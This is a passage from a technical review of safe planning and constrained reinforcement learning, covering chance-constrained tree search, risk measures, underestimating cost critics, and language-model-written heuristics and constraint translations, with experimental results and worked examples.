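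When the search stops, the agent takes the best action for which the tree contains no unsafe belief. This check covers only the tree built so far, so an unsafe action can pass if the search has not yet sampled the observation that would reveal the danger.

To reduce this gap, the algorithm also tests the belief after an action but before any observation. This belief averages over all possible observations, including those that the search has not sampled. The extra test mattered a great deal in a task where a robot had to push a puck into a goal without either of them touching the edge. The search ran 1,500 rounds per decision, and each setting had 20 trials:

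| Required probability of safety, δ | Extra test | Safe trials | Trials in which the puck reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | No | 6 | 18 |
| 0.7 | Yes | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | No | 4 | 18 |
| 1 | Yes | 20 | 0 |

With δ = 1 and no extra test, every belief in the tree was completely safe according to the model, yet 16 of 20 trials were unsafe. With the extra test, the robot was always safe but never completed the task.

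A lower threshold allows risk to build up over a journey. In a navigation task with δ = 0.8, the robot hit an obstacle in 18 of 50 trials of up to 20 steps.

An early version of the search could also reject every action, including standing still, because its beliefs included positions in which the robot had already hit an obstacle. These remained unsafe whatever the robot did next. The fix was to remove them before each simulated action, on the grounds that a robot still operating has not crashed.

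### How exploration can make a planner too timid

Including unsafe actions in its averages can also make a search too cautious. Suppose a robot beside a cliff has four possible actions, one of which takes it over the edge. If the search tries them equally often, a quarter of the simulated runs end in a fall, so it estimates the risk at that position as 25 percent. The true minimum risk is zero, because the robot can avoid the fatal action. Far from the cliff, where all four actions are safe, the estimated risk is also zero. A planner that relies on these averages may therefore keep the robot away from the cliff, even if its goal is there.

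Zhitnikov and Indelman identify this problem in CPFT-DPW, which applies a penalty weight to constraint cost. They set the cost limit to zero, so any sampled violation exceeds it and the weight can only rise. The planner then looks for places where even its exploratory actions are safe. Actions near the root affect the planner most, because more simulated runs include them.

One experiment used a simulated Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that had to reach an exit without entering a forbidden rectangle. With 1,000 rounds of search per decision, neither CPFT-DPW nor the algorithm that deletes unsafe actions had a collision in 70 trials. But CPFT-DPW moved as far as possible from the rectangle and never reached the exit. Its average reward was about −46,500, compared with −28,100 for the other algorithm. The budget was zero, which is the setting most likely to produce this excessive caution, but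 CC-POMCP was also too cautious in Manhattan with budgets above zero.

With very little searching, CPFT-DPW took too much risk instead. In a task with a cliff and a pit, the agent did not know its exact position, and the safe ground around its target was narrower than its uncertainty, so jumping directly there always risked a crash. With only 15 rounds of search per decision, CPFT-DPW crashed in 16 of 70 trials, while the algorithm that deletes unsafe actions crashed in none. CPFT-DPW still had the better average reward, −76 against −115, because the reward did not include the harm of a crash.

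### Optimistic and pessimistic cost assumptions

In all of these methods, the simulator needs an assumed cost for each action. Cordeiro and colleagues studied this choice for a drone that visits sensors in a field and must reach a charging station before it runs out of time or battery. Each action has two worst-case cost estimates, an optimistic one for normal conditions and a pessimistic one for conditions such as strong wind. An action usually costs less than even the optimistic estimate, so that estimate is not a lower bound.

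The planner (MC)²TS uses an idea from real-time computing called mixed criticality, which separates essential tasks from optional ones. It plans with optimistic costs but reserves enough resources to finish the essential tasks if costs turn out to be high. After each action, the drone compares its consumption with the optimistic forecast. If it has used more, it skips optional tasks until consumption is back within the forecast.

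Suppose the drone has a budget of 50 and plans to take two optional photographs before reading an essential sensor. Each action costs 10 by the optimistic estimate and 20 by the pessimistic one. A purely pessimistic planner estimates a total of 60 and drops a photograph. A purely optimistic planner estimates 30 and adds two more tasks, which leaves no reserve. (MC)²TS keeps the original plan. In the worst case, the first photograph costs 10 and the second costs 20, which leaves exactly 20 for the sensor. If the first photograph costs 20, the drone skips the second and finishes with at least 10 left.

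Cordeiro and colleagues generated 50 random fields, each with 15 targets, and ran each planner 100 times on every field. A drone that failed to reach the charging station scored zero. In normal conditions, (MC)²TS reached more targets than the pessimistic planner whenever the budget was too small to visit them all. In bad conditions, the optimistic planner often ran out of resources midway if its budget was small, even though it switched to pessimistic estimates after the first overrun. Even at larger budgets, it reached fewer targets than (MC)²TS. The reserve in (MC)²TS protects the essential tasks only if actual costs stay within the pessimistic estimates, so the method still requires a reliable upper limit on each cost.

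### Putting risk in the objective

More recent work by Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search*, has no budget at all. Their search minimises the entropic risk measure of the total cost Z,

(1/β) ln E[exp(βZ)],

which gives extra weight to very costly runs. The parameter β sets the degree of caution, and as it approaches zero, the measure becomes the ordinary average. Suppose one plan always does 6 units of damage, while another does none in nine runs out of ten and 50 in the tenth. The second has the lower average, 5 units. With β = 0.1, however, its entropic risk is about 27.6, while that of the first plan is still 6, so the search prefers the first.

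The algorithm replaces the averages in the tree with entropic estimates. Because it minimises cost, it subtracts the exploration bonus from each action's estimate and picks the action with the lowest result. Santos and colleagues prove that the estimate at the root converges to the best achievable value. The error bound grows exponentially with β, so more cautious settings, which have a higher β, need more simulated runs.

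A more intuitive measure is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, the average cost over a chosen share of the worst runs. For the worst tenth of runs, it is 50 units for the gamble and 6 for the plan without uncertainty. But tree search computes each state's value from the values of the states that follow, and Santos and colleagues note that only the entropic measure can be broken down this way. Zhitnikov and Indelman suggest using CVaR within a single belief instead, where it can measure how far into an obstacle the robot might be in the worst cases.

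Neither measure by itself limits the probability of an accident. With an entropic objective, a large enough saving in ordinary costs can still outweigh a small chance of disaster. Someone who needs to keep that chance below 5 percent would have to try different values of β and check the execution risk of each resulting policy.

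## Constraint costs learned from experience

Every lower bound on damage so far has relied on a model that lists the costs and outcomes of each action. An agent without such a model can instead record its past runs and train a program, usually a neural network, to predict future damage from those records. The estimate can be too high or too low, and nobody has proved a limit on the error.

Reinforcement learning agents usually estimate constraint costs with a cost critic, which predicts the total cost an agent will incur if it takes a given action in a given state and then follows its current policy. An admissible heuristic, by contrast, never exceeds the lowest cost that any policy could achieve. Even a perfectly accurate critic's estimate can exceed that minimum if the current policy is poor, so a search that used it for pruning could discard feasible plans.

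### How training pushes cost estimates down

A critic usually learns from its own predictions. Its training target for a state is the observed cost of one step plus its estimate for the next state. If the agent chooses actions with low estimated costs, these targets tend to be too low.

Suppose the last junction before the clinic has two roads, and each does exactly 4 units of damage. The critic's estimate for each road is equally likely to be 3 or 5, independently of the other, so it is right on average. The agent takes the road with the lower estimate. This estimate is 3 in three cases out of four and 5 in the fourth, when both estimates are 5, so it averages 3.5.

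One junction earlier, two roads each do 1 unit of damage and lead to a junction like the last one. The true total is 5, but the training targets average 1 + 3.5 = 4.5. If the critic's error here is again 1 unit up or down, the lower of the two estimates averages 4. The shortfall grows by half a unit with every junction:

| Junctions left | True remaining damage | Average estimate for the chosen road |
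|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 |

With a budget of 5, a vehicle four junctions away appears to be within the limit, although every route exceeds it by 2. This is the optimizer's curse, made worse because the agent trains on the favourable errors. A search would replace the estimates with the model's costs as it expanded the roads, but this agent has to drive a road to learn its cost.

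Such errors matter more for costs than for rewards. If all estimates are 20 percent too low, the action with the highest reward still looks best, but a route that does 6 units of damage appears to do 4.8 and is accepted under a limit of 5. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes a further effect in primal-dual methods. Like CC-POMCP, these methods give constraint cost a weight λ, and they alternate between improving the policy and adjusting λ. If the true cost is just over the limit and the estimate is just under it, λ falls when it should rise.

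Wu and colleagues measured the error in SAC-Lag, a standard method of this kind, on two simulated tasks. During training, they ran the current policy for 100 test episodes at a time and compared the average cost with the critic's estimate. The critic severely underestimated the cost, and the policy often broke the limit. SAC-Lag is an off-policy method, so it also learns from runs by earlier versions of the policy. This makes the errors larger, because the current policy visits different states from those in the older runs.

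Cost critics can underestimate costs even when they learn from the current policy's own runs. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, tested two methods that learn this way, CPO and PID Lagrangian. They compared each critic's estimates with the average cost over 1,000 episodes and found consistent, significant underestimation in several environments. They consider this a key cause of constraint violations during training, because the agent takes actions with high reward and high cost that look safe.

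### Adding a margin for uncertainty

Wu and colleagues replace the critic's estimate with an upper confidence bound, a figure that the true cost will probably not exceed. They train several critics on the same records, starting each from different random weights, and calculate

average of the estimates + k × their standard deviation.

Suppose four critics estimate the quarry route's damage at 3, 4, 5 and 6 units. The average of 4.5 is within the budget of 5, although the true figure is 6. The standard deviation is about 1.12. Adding half of it (k = 0.5, the value Wu and colleagues use for most tasks) to the average gives a bound of about 5.06, which exceeds the budget, so the route fails the test. Adding this term to a cost steers the agent away from actions it has rarely tried, whereas UCT adds a similar bonus to rewards to draw the search towards them.

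The margin depends on disagreement between the critics. If all four estimated 4.5, the standard deviation would be zero and the dangerous route would pass. This can easily happen with a rare hazard, because records without accidents give the critics no data from which to predict one. In one task where costs were sparse, the bound did not overestimate the cost early in training, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of learning from so few costly events.

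A bound that is too high has its own drawback, because it rules out good policies. CAL, the full algorithm of Wu and colleagues, therefore tries to shrink the margin over time. It uses an effective price of

λ + c × (estimated cost − limit),

or zero if this is negative. With λ = 2 and c = 10, an estimate 0.1 above the limit immediately raises the price to 3, and one 0.1 below lowers it to 1. The policy then swings less widely around the limit, so new records come from a narrower range of states. The critics come to agree about those states, and the margin gets smaller.

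The experiments used simulated robots that press buttons or push boxes among obstacles, and others that run under a speed limit. CAL earned about as much reward as the best on-policy methods, with far fewer training steps and violations. When Wu and colleagues set k to zero, violations rose significantly, and in two of the button tasks the agent never settled on a policy that met the constraint. Larger values of k generally reduced the cost, but very large ones also reduced the reward.

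CAL was also tested on an advertising platform, with 204.8 million bids for 47,244 advertisers over four weeks. The policy could change only once a week, and the constraint was each advertiser's target return on spending. In the third and fourth weeks, CAL brought in 3.5 and 2.4 times the payments of the next best method. Even with the margin, its violation rates were 18 and 17 percent, compared with 19.5 to 23 percent for the other methods.

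### A memory of unsafe states

MICE, the method of Gao and colleagues, raises cost estimates mainly near states where the agent has already incurred a cost:

1. Store the states in which the latest version of the policy incurred a cost.
2. For each new state, find the 10 most similar states in this memory.
3. Calculate the similarity to each as 0.001 / (distance² + 0.001), add these up and take the square root.
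4. Multiply the result by a weight β and add it to the observed cost when training the critic.

An identical state has a similarity of 1, but a state at a distance of 0.1 has a similarity of only 0.09, so the extra penalty falls quickly with distance. The weight β rises when the critic's estimates are below the agent's actual costs and falls when they are above. It also shrinks with every update, so the penalty eventually disappears.

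Gao and colleagues use this to prove that the estimates converge to the true values. The proof assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and that a finite table holds a separate entry for each state and action, so it does not cover the neural networks in their experiments.

The eight main tasks were four navigation tasks and four running tasks with speed limits. Each task had a cost limit of 25, and Gao and colleagues trained for 10 million steps with each of six random seeds. In the running tasks, the average cost with MICE stayed within the limit throughout training. In the navigation tasks, MICE had significantly fewer violations than the other methods and earned similar or higher rewards. The critic's error also approached zero.

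Any extra penalty makes an agent more cautious, so the improvement might have had little to do with the memory. To check this, Gao and colleagues replaced the memory's penalty with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. Rewards fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. So it seems to matter where the penalty applies, not only how large it is.

Gao and colleagues also prove a limit on the new policy's expected cost after each update:

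d − I + √(2φ) γ ε / (1 − γ)².

Here d is the budget, I is the expected extra charge, φ is the largest permitted change in the policy, and γ is the discount factor, which gives later costs less weight. ε is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose one action. The limit is lower than CPO's because of I, but it is very loose. With the experiments' settings of φ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the last term is about 1,400 ε. Even with an ε of 0.1, the limit would allow the policy to exceed a budget of 25 by about 140 units, minus I.

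The memory is empty until the agent has reached an unsafe state. Where reaching one would do too much harm, as in driving, Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing records. Some methods learn entirely from records. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents DRCORL, which trains its cost critic to be pessimistic and keeps the new policy close to the one that produced the records. Guo and colleagues prove a limit on how much the new policy's expected cost can exceed the old one's, which depends on how far the two policies differ. If the old policy exceeded the cost budget, this bound does not guarantee that the new one will stay within it.

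### Missing hazards and underestimated ones

A better critic helps only with harm that the cost includes. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on world models, which are learned models that predict the consequences of actions. It distinguishes hazards that the cost or constraint omits from hazards that are included but underestimated because the model predicts the wrong state or cost.

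More records or a wider margin can correct an underestimate, but neither helps when the cost leaves out a hazard. If the cost counts only damage to the vehicle, the critic will not learn about a water pipe that the vehicle crushes on every drive, even after a thousand more drives, unless someone adds damage to the pipe to the cost.

Errors in the records can also make a listed hazard look harmless. Suppose the policy proposes the quarry road, a safety driver takes the ridge instead, and the log pairs the proposed action with the 2 units of damage observed on the ridge. A critic trained on this log will learn that the quarry road causes 2 units of damage. Wang and colleagues therefore stress the difference between the action a policy proposes and the action the agent carries out. A world model that compresses the agent's observations can also lose a hazard that has little effect on the reward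 or on the detail the model learns to reproduce.

Wu, Gao, Guo and their colleagues all train policies that choose actions directly, without a search. Their results are evidence about how critics err, but they do not measure what a search would do with the same critic, which depends on how the search uses it. If the critic supplies only a heuristic and the search has a correct model of the costs, the final check still catches any plan that exceeds the limit.

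The check is much weaker when the costs come from a learned world model, because it repeats the model's errors. Wang and colleagues explain that search favours plans whose predicted outcomes are too optimistic, which makes those errors more dangerous. A model that is well calibrated on average can therefore be overconfident about the plans that the planner selects. A warning of high uncertainty helps only if the planner uses it to rank plans.

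### When a safe route looks too dangerous

An agent that underestimates how much a road will damage its vehicle will drive there and collect a record that corrects the estimate, though the drive may harm the vehicle. If it overestimates the damage, it stays away and never gets that record. Adding margins and penalties to the estimate can therefore make the agent avoid a safe road permanently.

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the problem in a maze with two paths to the goal. The short path costs 2 if it is clear and 20 if a guard is there, and the agent cannot see the guard in advance. The long path always costs 4. The agent must keep its CVaR, the average cost over the worst 5 percent of runs, within a limit of 5.

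If the guard is present 15 percent of the time, the short path costs 4.7 on average, which would satisfy a budget on expected cost. But the worst 5 percent of runs all cost 20, so only the long path meets the stricter limit. McCarthy and colleagues also added a small bonus along the long path because agents in early experiments did not explore that path enough.

They trained three algorithms ten times each. SAC-Lag, which limits only the expected cost, always learned the short path. WCSAC applies the stricter limit, but in many runs it learned neither path and never reached the goal. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to an overestimate of the long path's cost, which they infer from the agent's behaviour rather than from a measurement of the critic. Their own algorithm, ORAC, found the long path more often:

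| Chance of a guard | WCSAC learned the long path | ORAC learned the long path |
|---|---|---|
| 15 percent | 6 of 10 times | 10 of 10 times |
| 10 percent | 3 of 10 times | 8 of 10 times |

ORAC extends WCSAC with a second policy used only to collect experience. This policy selects actions with a high upper bound on reward and a low *lower* bound on cost. Suppose two critics estimate the long path's cost at 5 and 9, which gives an average of 7 and a standard deviation of 2. In the maze, ORAC subtracts two standard deviations from the average to get 3, so the path appears to be within the limit and the agent is more likely to try it. When the agent does, it finds that the cost is 4. The main policy still learns from the cautious estimates, which the new records have now corrected.

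The same rule can make a dangerous path look safe, and the agent then takes that path in the environment. Threshold UCT also uses optimistic cost estimates, but only in simulated runs. McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that ORAC does not guarantee safety during exploration and is meant to produce a safe policy by the end of training.

The results after training were mixed in three other tasks. In the two navigation tasks, PointGoal and PointButton, the cost limit was 10. In the third, the agent controlled the temperature of a building during occasional power cuts, with a limit of 720. The table compares average reward and CVaR:

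| Task and share of worst runs | Reward, WCSAC | Reward, ORAC | CVaR, WCSAC | CVaR, ORAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal, worst half | 33.8 | 34.2 | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| PointGoal, worst quarter | 32.1 | 32.8 | 10.6 | 10.0 |
| PointButton, worst half | 14.2 | 13.9 | 11.9 | 9.6 |
| PointButton, worst quarter | 10.1 | 11.2 | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| Building, worst twentieth | −1,418 | −1,299 | 700 | 703 |

In PointButton, ORAC met the limit for the worst half of runs and WCSAC did not, but ORAC exceeded the limit for the worst quarter by more than WCSAC did. All the differences in the navigation tasks are smaller than the variation between training runs. The maze is therefore the best evidence for ORAC, but it is a favourable case because the path the agent had to try was safe.

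### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

One compromise in theoretical work is to make the agent optimistic about reward and pessimistic about constraint cost. The algorithms OptPess-LP (2021) and DOPE (2022) both do this. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024) refine the approach in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* with an algorithm called DOPE+. The agent repeats a task with a fixed number of steps and a budget B on expected cost. It does not know the costs, the rewards or the probabilities of each outcome.

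Before each run, DOPE+ estimates the cost of every action as

average observed cost + R + U.

The term R allows for error in the average and shrinks as the agent tries the action more often. U allows for error in the outcome probabilities, because a policy can also exceed the budget by reaching costly states more often than estimated. DOPE+ adds larger multiples of R and U to the reward estimate, so an action the agent has rarely tried looks both costly and rewarding. It then solves a linear program to find the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is within budget.

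On the icy map, suppose the vehicle knows that the ridge route does 3 units of damage on average. It has never taken the quarry route and knows only that the damage there cannot exceed 20. With an expected budget of 5, it can safely take the quarry with probability 2/17, or about 12 percent, since

15/17 × 3 + 2/17 × 20 = 5.

Optimism about the travel time gives the vehicle a reason to do so. As the records lower the upper estimate from 20 towards the true figure of 6, the permitted probability rises towards 2/3, the best policy's value. The true expected damage never exceeds 5 during this process. Under a hard budget of 5, the vehicle could not make even the first trip.

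This works only because the vehicle starts with one route known to be safe. Without any records, every policy appears to exceed the budget, so the linear program has no solution. Yu and colleagues therefore assume that the agent starts with a policy whose expected cost, b, is known and below B. DOPE+ follows this policy until it has enough records for the program to have a solution.

A small gap between b and B makes this phase much longer. Suppose R and U together add 6/√N units to the estimated damage of the ridge route after N runs. With a budget of 5, the route passes the test after 9 runs, because 3 + 6/3 = 5. With a budget of 4, it needs 36. For H steps, S states and A actions, Yu and colleagues prove that a number of runs on the order of

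H³S²A / (B − b)²

is enough, where each step costs at most 1. For a problem with 10 steps, 100 states, 4 actions and a gap of 2, this is 10 million runs, before constants and logarithmic factors.

In return, DOPE+ guarantees with high probability that the policy's expected cost is within budget on every run, so a run with a low expected cost cannot offset one that is over budget. The actual cost of a run can still exceed the budget, because the guarantee covers only expected cost.

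The price of this guarantee is lost reward. Regret is the total reward that the agent loses over K runs compared with always following the best feasible policy. These are the proven limits on regret and on total expected overspending, again without constants and logarithmic factors:

| Algorithm | Regret | Overspending |
|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP, which allows violations while learning | H²S√(AK) | H²S√(AK) |
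| OptPess-LP | H³S√(SAK) / (B − b) | 0 |
| DOPE | H³S√(AK) / (B − b) | 0 |
| DOPE+ | H^2.5 S√(AK) / (B − b) | 0 |

Because regret grows with √K, the average loss per run falls as the agent gains experience. DOPE+ improves on DOPE by reducing U. DOPE assumes that a wrong prediction at any step could affect the cost by as much as H. Yu and colleagues show that such large effects cannot occur at every step of the same run, which reduces the main part of U by a factor of about √H.

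DOPE+ is a planner, since it calculates a policy from a learned model before each run. But its linear program covers every state from the start, whereas i-dual adds states only as needed. The DOPE+ guarantee therefore does not cover a search that prunes with learned estimates. Yu and colleagues tested DOPE+ and DOPE for 200,000 runs on a problem with three states and 30 steps. Neither algorithm exceeded the expected budget on any run, and DOPE+ had lower regret.

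## Estimates and pruning rules written by language models

A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, can write a heuristic from a description of the problem, without the records of past runs that a cost critic needs. It can also score states, turn a person's request into limits, or choose which branches to drop. None of this output comes with the proof that makes classical pruning safe, so each use needs another safeguard.

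### Heuristics written as code

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, had language models write heuristics as Python programs. Each model wrote 25 candidates for each domain (a family of problems with the same kinds of objects and actions), and the planner kept the one that solved the most training problems. Of 720 test problems, most of them much larger than the training problems, the planner solved 373 with DeepSeek R1's heuristics and 243 with hFF, a standard heuristic.

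The prompt states that the heuristic does not have to be admissible. The plans are still valid, because the search builds them from the problem's real actions and uses the heuristic only to decide which state to expand next. Under a damage budget, such a heuristic is therefore suitable for estimating travel time but not for pruning on damage, because an overestimate could remove the only feasible plan. An infinite estimate of travel time is also risky, since planners usually discard states with infinite estimates. The prompt includes a reminder to give every solvable state a finite value, but nothing enforces this.

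### A heuristic with a machine-checked proof

Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, require a proof instead. A coding agent based on a language model writes both the heuristic and a proof of its admissibility in Lean, a programming language with a small built-in program that checks every step of a proof. The agent has to prove two properties, where c(a) is the cost of action a:

h(s) = 0 for every goal state s,

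h(s) ≤ c(a) + h(s′) for every action a that leads from s to s′.

The second property is consistency, which means that h falls by at most the cost of each action. Since h is also zero at the goal, it never exceeds the cost of a plan that reaches the goal, so it is admissible.

In one domain, a lift takes passengers to their floors, and every action costs 1. The agent's heuristic is

2 × passengers waiting + passengers aboard + other floors the lift must visit.

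A waiting passenger has to board and leave, while one already aboard only has to leave. No single action lowers the total by more than 1, so the heuristic is consistent. If the lift is on floor 1 and a passenger is waiting on floor 2 to go to floor 3, the estimate is 2 + 0 + 2 = 4, which is exact. If a second passenger is waiting on floor 3 to go to floor 2, the estimate rises to 6, but the shortest plan takes 7 actions because the lift has to visit one of the floors twice. The proof guarantees that the estimate never exceeds the true cost, but it does not limit how far the estimate can fall below that cost.

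A heuristic that is zero everywhere would also be easy to prove admissible, so LeanPlan accepts a heuristic only if it solves at least as many training problems as Scorpion, a leading optimal planner, and expands fewer states in total on the problems that both solve. LeanPlan also rejects proofs that skip steps or add new axioms.

A proof may depend on assumptions about the problems, for instance that no block has two others directly on top of it. LeanPlan checks these assumptions before each search and rejects any problem that breaks them.

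Pereira and colleagues tested LeanPlan on ten domains from a planning competition and three new ones that the model could not have seen in public training data. The agent produced a proved heuristic for all thirteen, taking about 70 minutes and about $17 per domain. With five minutes per problem, LeanPlan solved 281 of the 900 competition problems and 67 of the 270 new ones, compared with 221 and 51 for Scorpion. One domain accounts for 42 of the 60 extra competition problems, and Scorpion did better in four of the ten. LeanPlan's advantage was greatest on problems with more objects than any training problem in their domain, where it solved 53 and Scorpion solved 13. LeanPlan refused three of the 1,170 problems because they broke an assumption.

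As with any lower bound, the proof applies only to the formal model. If the map lists 1 unit of damage for the road out of the quarry when the true damage is 4, a bound of 1 is provably admissible, and the quarry route passes even the final check. Pereira and colleagues warn that an inaccurate model can still lead to unsafe plans.

LeanPlan does not yet handle safety budgets either, since it requires every action to cost 1. If c(a) were the damage from each action, the same two properties would establish a lower bound on damage, but nobody has shown that an agent can prove useful bounds on damage. LeanPlan also uses a very large number in place of infinity, so its proofs do not certify that a state is a dead end. When a search fails, LeanPlan reports only that it found no plan, so one may still exist.

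In *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning*, Phung, Drexler and colleagues (2026) have a language model write a program that chooses which parts of a problem to keep. The planner solves the simplified problems and combines their costs into a lower bound on the cost of solving the original. Every choice gives an admissible heuristic, so the heuristics don't need separate proofs, and a bad choice only makes the search slower. On several domains, the planner solved as many problems with these heuristics as with the best general-purpose ones, and they took much less time per state.

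### Scoring unfinished solutions

Many searches with language models have no formal model in which to prove a bound. Each action may be a step of reasoning or a call to a software tool, and a language model scores the unfinished solutions. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) tested tree search guided by a model trained to score individual steps. The tree search used more computation than generating several complete solutions and picking the one with the highest score, but was no more accurate. The scores were most reliable for complete solutions, while tree search relies on scores for incomplete ones.

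*PAC-CF* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a search permanently drops low-scoring branches. In one example, the task is to make 24 from the numbers 4, 7, 8 and 8. Three possible first steps score 82, 80 and 76. Only the third, which divides 8 by 8, can lead to a solution, but a search that keeps only the two highest-scoring steps discards it.

Averaging more scores does not necessarily stop a pruning rule from dropping the best choice. Qian and colleagues had a language model score the next city to visit on 24 shortest-tour problems with 50 cities each. They looked at decisions where the best choice was not the nearest city. Averaging 16 scores instead of using one reduced the gap between the best choice and the top-scoring one from about 21 to 12 points, but the best choice still ranked fifth on average. A rule that kept the top four candidates dropped the best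 choice 64 percent of the time, and did so at least once on each of the 24 problems.

Averaging scores removes random errors but not consistent ones. Suppose each average can be wrong by up to 3 points however many scores go into it. Two candidates' averages must differ by more than 6 points to establish which candidate is better. Because the errors can also shrink the measured difference by up to 6 points, only a true difference of more than 12 points guarantees a measured difference of more than 6.

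### Calibrating the decision to drop a branch

Nobody knows the largest possible error in practice, so PAC-CF sets a threshold from past searches:

1. Run the original search on a set of calibration tasks, without the new pruning rule, and record the average of four scores for each candidate.
2. Use a separate checking program, the verifier, to find the candidates that led to an accepted solution. Call these valid.
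3. At each decision with a valid candidate, calculate how far the best-scoring valid candidate is below the top score. Keep the largest such gap for each task.
4. Sort these gaps and choose a threshold that covers 95 percent of tasks, with a small correction for the size of the set. With 99 tasks, it is the 95th smallest gap.
5. In new searches, drop a candidate only if its score is further below the top score than this threshold.

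If a new task comes from the same source as the calibration tasks, its largest gap is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The probability that it is within the threshold is therefore at least 95 percent. In that case, the rule keeps at least one valid candidate at every decision on the original search's path that had one. (The figure excludes tasks where the original search never came across a valid candidate.)

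PAC-CF's guarantee is much weaker than that of pruning by an admissible heuristic. A true lower bound never removes a feasible plan on any problem that the model covers, while PAC-CF may drop every valid candidate at some decision in up to one task in twenty. Even when it keeps a valid candidate, that candidate may lead to a worse solution than one it drops. Dropping branches also changes which states the search visits next, and the guarantee covers only the original path. Changing the scoring model, the search method or the type of task requires recalibration.

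For a safety limit, the outcome also depends on what the verifier checks. If it checks only that the vehicle reaches the clinic, the quarry route counts as valid, so PAC-CF could prune the ridge route, keep the quarry route and still satisfy its guarantee. If the verifier also checks damage, the guarantee protects a safe route but does not limit how many unsafe routes also remain.

Qian and colleagues tested PAC-CF on arithmetic puzzles, block stacking and tool use, with five search methods and limits of 100 to 500 model requests per task. On average, it saved 6 to 9 percent of requests. Performance rose by about 1 point at the limit of 100 requests, and the gains at 300 and 500 were too small to distinguish from zero. On the arithmetic puzzles, the success rate fell by 1 to 2 points. With a limit of 100 requests and PAC-CF choosing the path itself, a valid candidate remained throughout in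 97.5 percent of the arithmetic searches and 99.8 percent of the block-stacking searches. These results are encouraging, but they cover only two kinds of puzzle and do not extend the guarantee.

### Turning a request into constraints

A language model can also write the constraints that limit a search. *Constraints-of-Thought* (Alrashedy, Srihari and colleagues, 2025) uses one to turn a player's description of a strategy for the board game Risk into pairs of an intention and a constraint, such as "place 5 troops on territory A". Monte Carlo tree search then considers only actions that meet the current constraint.

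A test on 100 examples compared enforcing the constraints before expansion with applying them only after generating candidates. Enforcing them earlier brought the proposed troop placement closer to the one the player had chosen, reducing the distance from 0.86 to 0.75, and cut the time per example from 13.6 to 9.8 seconds. The later filter often failed because a candidate had already broken a constraint at an early step. As in the fast corridor, early pruning avoids expanding useless states.

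In another test on 200 examples, however, removing the constraints but keeping the intentions raised the distance only from 0.51 to 0.52, while removing both raised it to 0.79. The constraints may therefore have improved the placements less than the comparison with filtering suggests.

Alrashedy and colleagues also put wrong troop numbers into 10, 20 and 30 percent of the constraints, and the placements got gradually worse. This is weak evidence about safety limits, because the test changed only the numbers, not the territories. If no candidate meets the constraint, the algorithm considers other legal actions instead. That is sensible in a board game, but a planner that treated a damage budget this way would ignore the budget whenever no candidate met it. A final check removes actions that break the constraints, which can leave an incomplete plan.

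Some constraints were too strict. One player planned to start from the yellow continent and spread 14 troops over five territories, but the system put all 14 on a single territory. Other constraints named the wrong territory. Of the territories in the extracted constraints, 18 percent were wrong, and the constraints omitted 19 percent of the territories the players had used. If the constraints were safety limits, the search would explore unsafe branches when one was missing and could prune safe branches when one was wrong.

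Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, found that adding one sentence to a planning problem often halved the share of correct plans. A typical addition requires whoever moves the red block to move the yellow block immediately afterwards. For the strongest model they tested, Gemini 3 Flash, the share fell by around 30 percent. In some tests, the model translated the problem into a formal language and a conventional planner solved it. After the model corrected its syntax errors, most remaining failures came from constraints it had left out or expressed wrongly. The planner can't detect such mistakes, because its plan satisfies the constraints as written.

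To guard against errors, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, reject doubtful translations. They translate each formula back into ordinary language, compare the result with the request, and check whether repeated translations agree. They use examples with known answers to set an acceptance threshold that keeps the probability of accepting a wrong formula at or below a chosen limit, such as 5 percent. With 199 examples and a 5 percent limit, at most 9 wrong formulas in the examples may pass the threshold. Like PAC-CF, the method assumes that new requests resemble the examples.

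The 5 percent refers to all requests, including those the system rejects. If it accepts only half of the requests, up to 10 percent of the accepted formulas may be wrong. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) presents an alternative that passes uncertain parts of a translation to a stronger model or back to the user.

### Deleting parts of the problem

Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Semantic Partial Grounding via LLMs*, use a language model to delete seemingly irrelevant objects, actions and conditions before the search begins. In an air travel domain, this made planning several times faster and raised the average plan cost only from 457 to 493. But 36 of the 175 reduced problems yielded no valid plan for the original problem.

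Such deletions can make the search miss a valid plan or return an invalid one. If the model deletes the ridge road, the search loses its only feasible route. If it deletes the condition that a bridge must be open, the search may return a route over a closed bridge. Checking the plan against the original problem catches the second error but does not restore the deleted road.

Letting the model choose the order of the search is safer. SEAL-C, an algorithm from *How Far are LLMs from Real Search?* (2025), explores the states that the model suggests first and turns to the others only if it finds no solution. A bad suggestion slows the search, but the search can still find every plan.

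### Two errors to check for

Before comparing speeds or success rates, a builder should find out whether the system can wrongly keep an unsafe branch, wrongly drop a safe one, or both. The answer depends mainly on what the language model controls:

| What the language model does | Can keep an unsafe branch | Can drop a safe branch |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a lower bound with a proof | Yes, until the final check | No |
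| Chooses only the order of the search | Yes, until the final check | No |
| Scores candidates, and the search drops the lowest | Yes, until the final check | Yes |
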